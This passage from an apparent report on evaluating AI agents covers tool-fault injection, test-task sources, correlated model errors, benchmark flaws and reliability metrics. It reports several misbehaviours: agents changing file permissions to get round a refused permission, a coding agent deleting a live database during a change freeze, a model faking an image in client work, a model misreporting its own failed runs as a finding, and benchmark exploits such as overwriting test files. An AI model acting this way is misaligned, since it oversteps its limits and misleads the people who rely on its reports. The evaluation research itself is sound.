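The studies also disagree about what counts as a good response to a refused permission. Kaynar and colleagues counted it as recovery when an agent changed the permissions on a locked file. When they allowed this, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. In AgentCheck, an agent has to report the refusal and fails if it works around it. The stricter rule is surely right for a customer's payment records, but a programmer may be happy for an agent to repair the permissions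 on a temporary file. Evaluators have to decide which rule applies before the test.

### Could the agent have known?

An agent can't detect a quiet fault without access to evidence of it, so He, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a fault in *SSCBench* only after showing that the agent could discover it by permitted means before relying on the false information. They also note that an agent may never take that opportunity. A test can then show that the agent believed something false, but not that it ignored contrary evidence.

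In one test, a customer asks an airline's AI agent to change a booking. The tool reports success but leaves the booking as it was. The agent can discover this by looking up the booking again. In 101 of 141 usable runs across five recent models, the agent relied on the false confirmation, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had been changed.

Those 101 runs are very different from one another. In 17 the agent had already seen the unchanged booking, in 27 it saw it only afterwards, and in 57 it never looked. Putting this together with the published figures for each model gives a clear pattern:

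| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Relied on the false confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before it used the information | 57 | 17 (30%) |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Never | 57 | 57 (100%) |

Every agent that didn't look first was fooled, compared with a minority of those that did. Agents that look may also be more careful in other ways, but a second experiment suggests that looking itself helps. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the booking back, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 out of 115 to zero, and the number in which it was fooled rose from 76 to all 115.

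The models differed widely in how often they looked first. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. GPT-5.6 Terra looked first in only 2 of 25 runs and usually checked too late. Claude Sonnet 5 looked first in 1 of 27 runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked in any of its 30. All four are newer than the models Kraishan tested, so newer models can still have the problem. A developer can make the check compulsory instead of relying on the model to do it.

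Seeing the relevant data isn't always enough for an agent to catch an error, though. In another test, He and colleagues changed the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. The agent received both dates in the same reply, but it used the wrong return date in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues recommend reporting separately whether an agent avoided the error, whether it later corrected what it said, and whether it undid any damage. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged booking too late, 26 stopped saying that the change had gone through. That helps a customer who is still in the conversation, but we can't tell from it whether the agents then made the change. Of the 17 agents that saw the evidence in time and still made the error, 14 were repeating it at the end.

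Evaluators can't yet leave this analysis entirely to a language model. The best automatic method found the exact step where an agent first relied on the false information in only 51% of cases. One judge was given a description of what would contradict the fault, but it still wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 agents that had met a fault without relying on it.

### Do larger models cope better?

Iannillo and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The agents used tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each model attempted 25 tasks three times in each of three agent frameworks. A language model scored the agents' work, and the average fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The agents still finished 93% of the runs, so a developer who only watched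 for crashes and timeouts would have noticed little wrong.

The larger and smaller models kept about the same share of their fault-free scores when faults were introduced, but the estimate is so uncertain that either model could have been considerably better. The larger model also finished fewer runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, though about half of that gap was present without faults. Because the two models scored almost the same on fault-free tasks, 8.37 and 8.13, the experiment compares size more than ability. It gives no reason to assume that a bigger model will cope better with faults, but it doesn't rule out that a more capable one would.

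Some runs did well because the agent hardly used its tools and so had little exposure to faults. In one, the larger model did a series of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for tool use. The average score fell by 60% across all runs, and by 67% when counting only those in which a fault occurred.

The framework may matter too. Agents built with LangChain lost less than the others, but they also ran into fewer faults, 2.3 per run compared with 8.6 for agents built with the framework that came with the benchmark. Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

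Gupta compared two agent designs using Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%). A more elaborate one that also wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). A gap this large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is weak evidence that simplicity helps.

Gupta also reports that limits on the number of requests did the most harm. The success rate was 93.75% with request limits, 97.5% with partial replies and 98.75% with timeouts. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by only four runs. Partial replies did little harm in this test, whereas Kaynar and colleagues found a 38.3% fabrication rate for truncated data. Differences in test design probably explain the gap. Gupta injected faults into fewer than a fifth of the calls and checked the final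 state, such as whether a meeting was in the calendar, while Kaynar and colleagues aimed the fault at data the agent needed and checked its answer.

### Actions that succeed without a confirmation

The most awkward fault for a shop is a refund that goes through but whose confirmation gets lost. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the request had never arrived. If it tries again, the customer may get the money twice, but if it assumes the refund succeeded, the customer may get nothing.

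Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested two safeguards against this in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. The software checks whether the action has already happened before it allows a retry. It also attaches an idempotency key to each request, which is a label that stays the same if the agent repeats the request. A service that supports such keys recognises the repeat and doesn't carry it out again.

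A small Gemini model was given two simulated tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. Each version of the agent ran 25 times per task and fault level. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and several other kinds of fault also occurred.

| Task and agent | Succeeded | Repeated an action |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account, plain retries | 64% | 72% |
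| Customer account, with safeguards | 100% | 20% |
| Invoice, plain retries | 96% | 76% |
| Invoice, with safeguards | 100% | 20% |

The invoice task shows how a success rate can hide this problem. The agent with plain retries almost always left a correct invoice, but in three quarters of the runs it wrote something more than once. Repeating a payment this way would have been a serious failure. The checker therefore has to count how often each action happened as well as inspect the final state.

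Most developers would probably see a smaller improvement, because the unprotected agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. An agent with ordinary instructions might have checked without being told to, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with its bookings.

The safeguards also left duplicates in a fifth of the runs. A system may take a while to show a change, and an agent that checks too early sees the old state, concludes that the action failed and repeats it. Somebody also has to write a check for every kind of action, and a careless one does harm. For example, a check that only tests whether an invoice exists will accept one with no amount. Each retry also gives the agent another chance to get something wrong. In a smaller side experiment, checking without retrying worked about as well as checking and then retrying, with success rates of about 80% and 72%.

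Developers also have to choose the key carefully. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent, the type of action, its contents and the time, rounded to an interval. If a customer is owed two separate refunds of the same amount and the requests don't include what each is for, the service could treat the second as a repeat. If the software recalculates the key for a retry in the next interval, the service will treat the retry as a new request. A key based on the order and the returned item would avoid both mistakes.

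*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows that preventing duplicate actions is only part of recovering from a tool failure. Xu recorded 96 responses from language models and replayed the proposed actions under different faults, so the experiment tests the software around an agent, not how the agent reacts. When a reply was lost or arrived late, simple versions of the software repeated the action in 66 out of 100 trials, while the version with all the safeguards never did.

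In the other 34 trials, the target system accepted the action only if the case was in a certain state. The first request changed that state, so the system rejected the second. A shop can get the same protection by replacing "send this customer €30" with "refund this shirt if it has not been refunded yet".

Xu then kept the keys but removed the step that checks the target system to see what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials on a Linux machine, the software couldn't tell whether the action had taken place. With that step, it resolved all 100. A key makes it safe to repeat a refund, but someone still has to check whether the customer got the money.

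The full set of safeguards cut the software's speed to about one seventh. That is unlikely to matter to a shop, since the Linux machine still completed 42 actions a second and a million returns a year is about one every half minute. A bigger drawback is that the software did not mark an action as complete without a saved record of it. When Xu made those saves fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, although they had reached the target system. For refunds, it may be better to stop and call a person than to guess, but developers should make that choice deliberately.

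### How realistic are injected faults?

Developers can inject faults that never happen in practice. To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through MCP. GPT-4o sorted them, and 13,824 described a failure clearly enough to use. Of these failures, 91% were permanent and 71% produced an explicit error, and the researchers injected faults in the same proportions.

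People report the problems they notice and can reproduce. They seldom report a service that fails for ten seconds and then recovers, and they never report a wrong value that nobody spots. The mixture therefore probably contains too few brief or silent faults, the kinds that agents handle worst. Iannillo and colleagues accept that reports favour persistent failures, and describe their mixture as a stress test.

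Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired in the experiment were temporary or intermittent, so it provides almost no information about whether agents retry sensibly. A permanent fault may also make a task impossible to finish, in which case a low score isn't a sign of brittleness. The experiment's wrong values came from swapping characters or words at random, which makes them easier to spot than an outdated value such as last week's price. It also left out truncated replies, which did the most damage in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues.

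Robots allow a more direct check, because researchers can run the same task in a simple simulation and a more realistic one. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel, Lilja and colleagues (2026) tested four robot agent designs in a text-only simulation and in one that models cameras and movement. They based some of their injected faults on failures in the more realistic simulation, such as a robot that reports that it has reached a viewpoint when it is somewhere else.

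With a 9-billion-parameter model, the injected faults lowered the success rate in the text simulation by about 6 percentage points on average. Moving 39 of the tasks to the more faithful simulation, with no injected faults, lowered it by 22 points, from 63% to 40%. Only 57% of the runs that succeeded in text also succeeded there. The two drops come from different sets of tasks, and a shop's agent doesn't have to deal with cameras that misidentify objects. Still, a list of injected faults can leave out most of what goes wrong in practice, even when the people who wrote it have watched the real failures.

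Most of these tests also inject one fault at a time or draw each fault independently, but real faults often occur together. If the shop's database is overloaded, the order records, stock levels and refund status may all be slow or out of date at once, so a careful agent that checks a second source may find wrong data there too. Mazumder and Lia did not test such combinations. Developers can begin with the faults in their own tools' error logs, but they will have to add wrong values themselves, because those don't appear in the logs.

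## Where can test tasks come from, if not from the agent?

Developers can draw test tasks from a tool's error log, which the agent doesn't control, or from real work. They can also commission tasks from experts, rebuild them from published accidents, generate them with a program or have another model write them. Each source supplies tasks that the agent would have left out, but each has its own gaps.

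| Source | What it adds | What it still leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of work and use | Awkward requests, about as often as they really occur | Requests nobody has made yet, and jobs that depend on unrecorded context | Working out the right answer to each request |
| Experts | Standards and traps that only practitioners know | Whatever the experts take for granted | Skilled people's time, for writing and marking |
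| Incident reports | Serious failures that nobody thought to test | Failures that nobody noticed or published | Rebuilding each incident as a runnable task |
| Rule-based generators | Unusual combinations, at known frequencies | Anything the rules don't mention | Writing the rules and a simulator |
| Other models | Cases that the agent misunderstands and the other model doesn't | Misunderstandings that both models share | Checking the tasks and answer keys |

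### Records of real work

The developers of the returns agent could draw 200 returns at random from last year's log. About 16 would be edge cases, including kinds the agent would never have generated. Somebody would have to work out the correct refund for each return, because the clerk may have made a mistake. The log can't include returns under next year's rules. If customers have dealt with the agent for a while, they may also have stopped asking for things it gets wrong.

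Software projects keep such records automatically, so *FeatureArc* could take its tasks from project histories. Records of conversations also show what happened during the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 20,574 real working sessions to study how developers correct an agent while it works, which a test of only the finished work would miss.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects come from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with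 the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents, so an evaluator can't save money by testing only short jobs and assuming that agents will do worse on long ones.

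This kind of test is expensive. *Remote Labor Index*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, values the original work at more than $140,000. The spending limit for Claude Fable 5 was $150 per project, or up to $36,000 for one run of the whole set. Human judges also cost money, and a model can't yet replace them. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier agents, but it then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model it supposedly showed.

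*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A past job makes a good test only if its brief and files contain everything a newcomer needs, so vague requests that depend on a phone call or on knowing the client tend to be left out. Those requests can be especially hard for agents.

### Tasks written by experts

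Experts can write tasks that depend on such context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning an experiment. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, roughly the background a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

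Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the marking criteria on average, but Hong and colleagues would still have rejected their work or sent it back for revision. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low limit on output length that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A checker that only looked for a complete report might have passed this report, but a researcher who knows the work would notice the mistake.

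The test has only 11 tasks, all from one organisation, so the choice of tasks strongly affects the score. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Adding one task with a perfect score would raise a plain average from 65% to about 68%. Dropping mastered tasks makes sense for a test that tracks progress on unsolved work, but the score then understates how much of the organisation's work an agent can do.

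Experts also take a long time to write and mark tasks, and they can forget to test things they find obvious. People who write tasks to break an agent avoid some of these omissions because they watch where it goes wrong.

### Incident reports

Incident reports describe failures that somebody has already suffered or demonstrated. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports. They found 602 candidates and, after merging duplicates, had 487 records from 2022 to 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation.

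In 92 of the records, the system failed without any trigger from an adversary, and 87 of these failures harmed somebody. In one case, in July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

Tests limited to attackers' inputs can't reveal such failures. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a security test that hides an attacker's instructions in a tool's reply. All of its 1,054 cases involve an attacker, and they correspond to only three of the registry's twelve types of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. That scope suits a test of resistance to attack, but a perfect score is not evidence that an agent can safely use a database unsupervised.

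Kumar and colleagues suggest covering the missing failures by varying the workload, the state of the environment, the agent's permissions and the conditions for recovery. An evaluator could turn the Replit incident into a task by giving an agent a copy of a database, a freeze on changes and a fault that is easiest to fix by breaking the freeze. The checker would compare the database before and after the agent's run. Evaluators have to build a task like this for every incident because the registry contains only descriptions, so it also has no success rates for agents.

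The registry also can't show how often agents fail. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, but that rises to 40% without the ten largest sources. The share depends heavily on who publishes, since security researchers mostly report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Failures that people prevented or never noticed are missing too. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they acknowledge.

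### Tasks generated by rules

A program can create test tasks by combining conditions without favouring the common ones. Five payment methods, four basket sizes, six delivery dates and three refund histories give 360 kinds of product return. The program can cover all of them, or draw them at any frequency the developers choose. The developers then know the exact weights for converting the results into a failure rate for real use.

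InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks, so 79 hand-made parts yield more than a thousand cases. Generating tasks this way takes almost no extra work, but many are near-duplicates, so they add less evidence than the same number of distinct tasks would.

Rules also make it easy to raise the difficulty once agents pass everything. SpireClimb tests agents on *Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game that generates a new sequence of opponents and rewards for every run. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest. GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% at the hardest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85%. An evaluator who tested only the basic difficulty would have missed this weakness.

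The weakness of this source is that a program never varies a condition its author left out. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, checks each solution on random numbers. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that KernelBench never varied the data's shape or memory layout, which inflated the measured share of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points. Similarly, a returns generator with "gift card" as a payment method but no expiry dates would produce thousands of returns without a single expired card.

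### Tasks written by other models

Another model can invent conditions that nobody listed, and the quality of its tests depends on how capable it is. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) compared tests for customer-service agents written by five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three Llama models with 70, 8 and 1 billion parameters. The paper's system divides an airline's or a shop's policy into separate rules and selects rules that could plausibly come up together. The model then writes a customer request and the agent's expected behaviour. Each model wrote 100 airline tasks and 95 retail tasks, and GPT-4o filled in the databases for all the tasks.

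Three model judges rated how well the expected behaviour matched the request and the policy. To measure difficulty, they also counted the rules each customer's request would break. The stronger models' tests were generally more consistent and harder. The tests fell in the expected order on all four measures for the airline, and in 92% of the comparisons for the shop.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged tests that they had partly written. But Gemini 2 Flash, which had written none, also put the tests in almost the expected order. A person who rated 50 of the tasks tended to agree with the judges too, most closely on the number of broken rules.

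No agent took these tests, so the experiment doesn't show which of them would best predict failures in use. Some of the tasks also had faulty answer keys. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight, but the expected behaviour is to first help change the booking and ask for a payment method. An agent that correctly went straight to the cancellation could therefore fail the test.

Koren and colleagues also rated the 50 hand-made airline tasks of τ³-bench. The requests in these tasks broke 0.4 to 0.6 rules on average, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for the strongest models' tests. This makes the model-written tests harder but not necessarily more realistic, since most real customers may ask for nothing forbidden. The model judges also gave τ³-bench low marks for consistency, partly because its answer keys give only the final outcome, and the judges counted the unstated steps as missing. A low mark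 from a model judge is therefore a good reason to review a task but not enough reason to delete it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model helps only where it is right and the agent is wrong. *SILENCER* reduced self-bias by pooling tests from several models, which works to the extent that their errors differ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

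both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In experiments with 15 open models, they trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Suppose the returns agent misreads 20% of the shop's unusual rules. The formula then shows how often it would share a mistake with various authors of the answer key:

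| Author of the answer key | Author's error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself, repeating every mistake | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| A model from the same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| A model from another family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| A more accurate model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |
| A fully independent author | 20% | 0 | 4% |

In this example, changing families helps a little, and choosing a more accurate author helps more. In the experiments, changing families did not consistently help. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of classifier but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

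Other measurements show that models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%, although some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A more accurate model would therefore make fewer mistakes when writing test tasks, but a larger share of them may be mistakes the agent makes too.

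Adding more models has limited value. The average correlation between the nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was 0.39. The formula for near-duplicate tasks gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) similarly found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). Even a calculation that allowed for the correlation between each pair of models predicted only 2.3%. Some of these problems may have faulty answer keys. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examines coding tasks that are considered easy but that all 19 tested agents failed.

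Agents also tend to fail in similar ways. In *CrossSWE* (2026), coding agents had to make matching changes in several software projects at once. Incompatible changes were the most common cause of failure for all five models, accounting for 44% of the GPT model's failures and 29% of DeepSeek's. If one of these models wrote the tests for another, it might well overlook the same incompatibilities.

People seem to add more variety to test tasks than models do. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found a wider range of errors in programs written by people than in programs written by models. This suggests that adding a few human-written tasks to a model-written set can help more than adding tasks from another model.

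Whoever writes the tests also shouldn't see the agent's solution. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code detected far fewer of its faults than tests written independently, because the errors in the code carried over into the tests. An evaluator who asks a second model for tests but shows it the agent's code may lose much of the benefit of using another model.

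Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, they can ask two models whether a return is on time and, separately, whether it is late. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The check misses mistakes that are consistent across the two questions. If both models wrongly count the 30 days from the order date, for instance, they will both answer that the return is late and that it is not on time.

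### Outside tests with faults of their own

A test from somebody else can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Their checks of "task validity" ask whether an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability in question. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed because they contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. Checks of "outcome validity" ask whether a pass really means that the agent did the task, and seven benchmarks had faults there too. The effects on scores were sometimes large:

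| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that did nothing passed every task in which the right response was to refuse | 38 points too high |
| KernelBench | Inputs varied too little | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The checker accepted empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
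| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the test came out | 28 points too low |

On the τ-bench airline tasks, the agent that did nothing beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task about how long a route would take, where the checker accepted "45 + 8 minutes" although the correct answer was 63 minutes. The same article reports that eight of the ten benchmarks didn't disclose known problems.

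Zhu and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, so their results show that even widely used benchmarks can have such faults, but not how common the faults are in general. A developer can look for them by running a reference solution, an agent that does nothing, and an agent that lists every possible answer.

Some benchmarks have improved since the audit in 2025. According to Koren and colleagues, τ³-bench fixes problems in earlier versions of τ-bench, and its developers have published a list of the repaired tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. But a new version can have new faults, and the websites it relies on can change again.

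Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which was not among the ten and tests whether agents can break into websites. The checker had counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not executed it. This inflated results by 32.5 percentage points.

Other evaluators have begun to use the checklist on their own work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) compares its test of research agents with the checklist and names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI has also started reviewing benchmarks. Later in October, Mantell and Stewart reported four new verdicts, with one benchmark verified and three found flawed. Four other benchmarks had published too little information for a verdict.

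### Leaks into training data

Even a flawless public test loses value once models have trained on it. Developers collect training data from the internet, where the tasks and their solutions may appear in repositories, papers and discussions. If an agent has an underlying success rate s and remembers the answers to a share m of the tasks,

score = m + (1 − m) × s

Perfect scores on old public tests are especially suspect, because an agent can get them by remembering the answers. An agent that can solve 60% of the tasks and remembers the answers to 30% of them will score 72%.

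To measure the leak, evaluators can write new tasks of the same kind. If the agent scores 72% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones, the formula gives m = 0.12/0.4, or 30%. This works only if the two sets are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange. Epoch AI's researchers worried that models knew too much about *Slay the Spire*, which is almost ten years old, so they also tested them on the 2026 sequel. At the hardest level, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its runs in the sequel and 17% in the original. But the sequel is easier, and top players' estimated win rate is also higher there, at about 95%. The result suggests that the agent doesn't depend entirely on its knowledge of the old game, but it can't show how much that knowledge helps.

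Answers can also leak during the test. KernelBench used to leave correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them. Keeping tasks out of training data doesn't prevent this, so evaluators also have to stop the agent from accessing the answers while it works.

Evaluators usually keep test tasks out of training data by never publishing them, but then outsiders can't inspect the tasks. Zhu and colleagues could find so many faults only because the ten benchmarks were open. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of the tasks and the checker's code, let an independent reviewer see the rest, and release old tasks once new ones have replaced them. Evaluators who use a model through its developer's servers also need an agreement that the developer won't train on what they send.

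Even a private set becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions of an agent, because the agent gradually adapts to those tasks. Evaluators need to replace the tasks periodically. This is expensive for a set like Epoch AI's, where experts write each new task, and cheaper for a generator, which can produce new combinations on demand. The shop gets new returns every day, and last week's cases can't have been in the training data of a model released last month, so the developers only have to work out the correct refunds and keep those cases away from the agent until the test.

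## How should a perfect score be followed up and reported?

On tasks from outside sources, developers can measure more than the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues, whose consistency formula appeared earlier, propose twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs go the same way, and robustness is whether results hold up when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

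They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require searching the web and working with files, while τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

### One metric from each group

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

As before, p is the success rate over repeated runs of a task. In a preprint, Rabanser and colleagues used a different formula that mistakenly scored every task with both successes and failures as zero. With the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36.

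fault robustness = success rate with faults / success rate without faults, capped at 1

This ratio does not measure how good the agent is to begin with. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton's public Holistic Agent Leaderboard, shows that the old model succeeded only 20.5% of the time but had a perfect fault robustness of 1.

Brier score = 1 − average of (stated confidence − result)²

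After each task, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the returns agent is 100% confident about every real return, it scores 0.94. If it is 100% confident about routine returns but only 25% confident about edge cases, it scores 0.985 with the same success rate. The lower confidence on edge cases makes the agent far more useful, because a clerk can take over those returns.

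safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule) × (average severity of those runs)

A language model reads the record of each run, looks for broken rules and rates the severity as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent can break a rule even in a run that ends well. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent skips the identity check because the caller knows the booking number. The caller is the right person, but someone who had guessed the number would also have got through.

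The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, but even the safety score can hide them. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model has a safety score of 0.96. It broke a rule in about 6% of runs. The average severity of these violations was 0.6, so at least one must have been in the most severe class.

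None of these metrics corrects for easy tasks. An agent that passes every run of its own 200 tasks has perfect outcome consistency, and if it is always certain of success, it has a perfect Brier score too.

### Is reliability improving?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress have raised success rates much more than reliability. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google shows the pattern:

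| Model | GAIA success | GAIA reliability | τ-bench success | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the reliability score has less room to rise. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, the weakest model succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but still scores 0.69 for reliability, while the best model scores 0.87. The GAIA results are better evidence of stagnation. On that benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than their predecessors but were no more reliable.

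In late November 2026, those two and Gemini 3.5 Flash were still the newest models in the tracker. All three came out in April or May, so the study can't show whether Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra is more reliable.

Reliability depends on the tasks as well as the model. GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. So a developer can't assume that a model's published reliability score applies to handling product returns.

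Nearly all the models scored close to 1 for fault robustness, which seems to contradict the experiments with broken tools described earlier. The test was probably too gentle. The software picked 20% of tool calls for a fault, but in the published pseudocode it then retried each of these calls up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. An error therefore reached the agent in only

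0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls

90% of the faults were explicit errors, the kind that agents handle best. Rewording the instructions revealed larger differences between the models. With reworded questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its original success rate on GAIA.

A reliability score of 0.89 doesn't mean that an agent will succeed 89% of the time. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to measure that probability, because a general-purpose agent has no fixed mix of tasks. A returns agent has a roughly fixed mix, so its developers can estimate its success rate in use.

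### An audit of 200 successes out of 200

The developers first record that the returns agent wrote the 200 tasks and their answer keys, and that the same model judged the results. A clerk therefore recalculates the refunds from the shop's rules, without seeing the agent's answers, and gets the same amounts. The clerk also notices that none of the tasks is an edge case.

Next, the developers go through last year's returns in random order until they have 50 edge cases. This takes about 625 returns, from which they also estimate that 8% of returns are edge cases. The clerk works out the correct refund for each edge case. With a true success rate of 25%, the agent should fail 37 or 38 of the 50.

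Suppose the agent fails 37 edge cases. The developers then run every edge case twice more and find that 11 pass all three times, 35 fail all three times and only 4 vary. Consistent failures are better than the same number of random ones, because the developers can look for what the failing cases have in common and either fix the problem or send such returns to a clerk.

They can now combine the two results. The measured success rate on edge cases is 26%, but 25% keeps the numbers the same as before:

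0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.94

Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used it after rewriting test questions in different styles and dropping rewrites that changed the meaning. Whether a rewrite kept the original meaning depended on how hard the question was, so the remaining questions could include too many easy ones. To correct for this, the researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each group the weight it had in the original test.

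Sampling error alone gives a range of about 92% to 96%. The 200 routine successes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5% on routine returns, which could lower the success rate by another 1.4 percentage points.

A bigger worry is that next year's returns may differ from last year's, for example if the shop starts selling gift cards. The next table shows the overall success rate for different shares of edge cases. The outer columns use the limits of the 95% interval for 13 successes out of 50.

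| Share of edge cases in use | If the agent solves 16% of them | 25% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| 8% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
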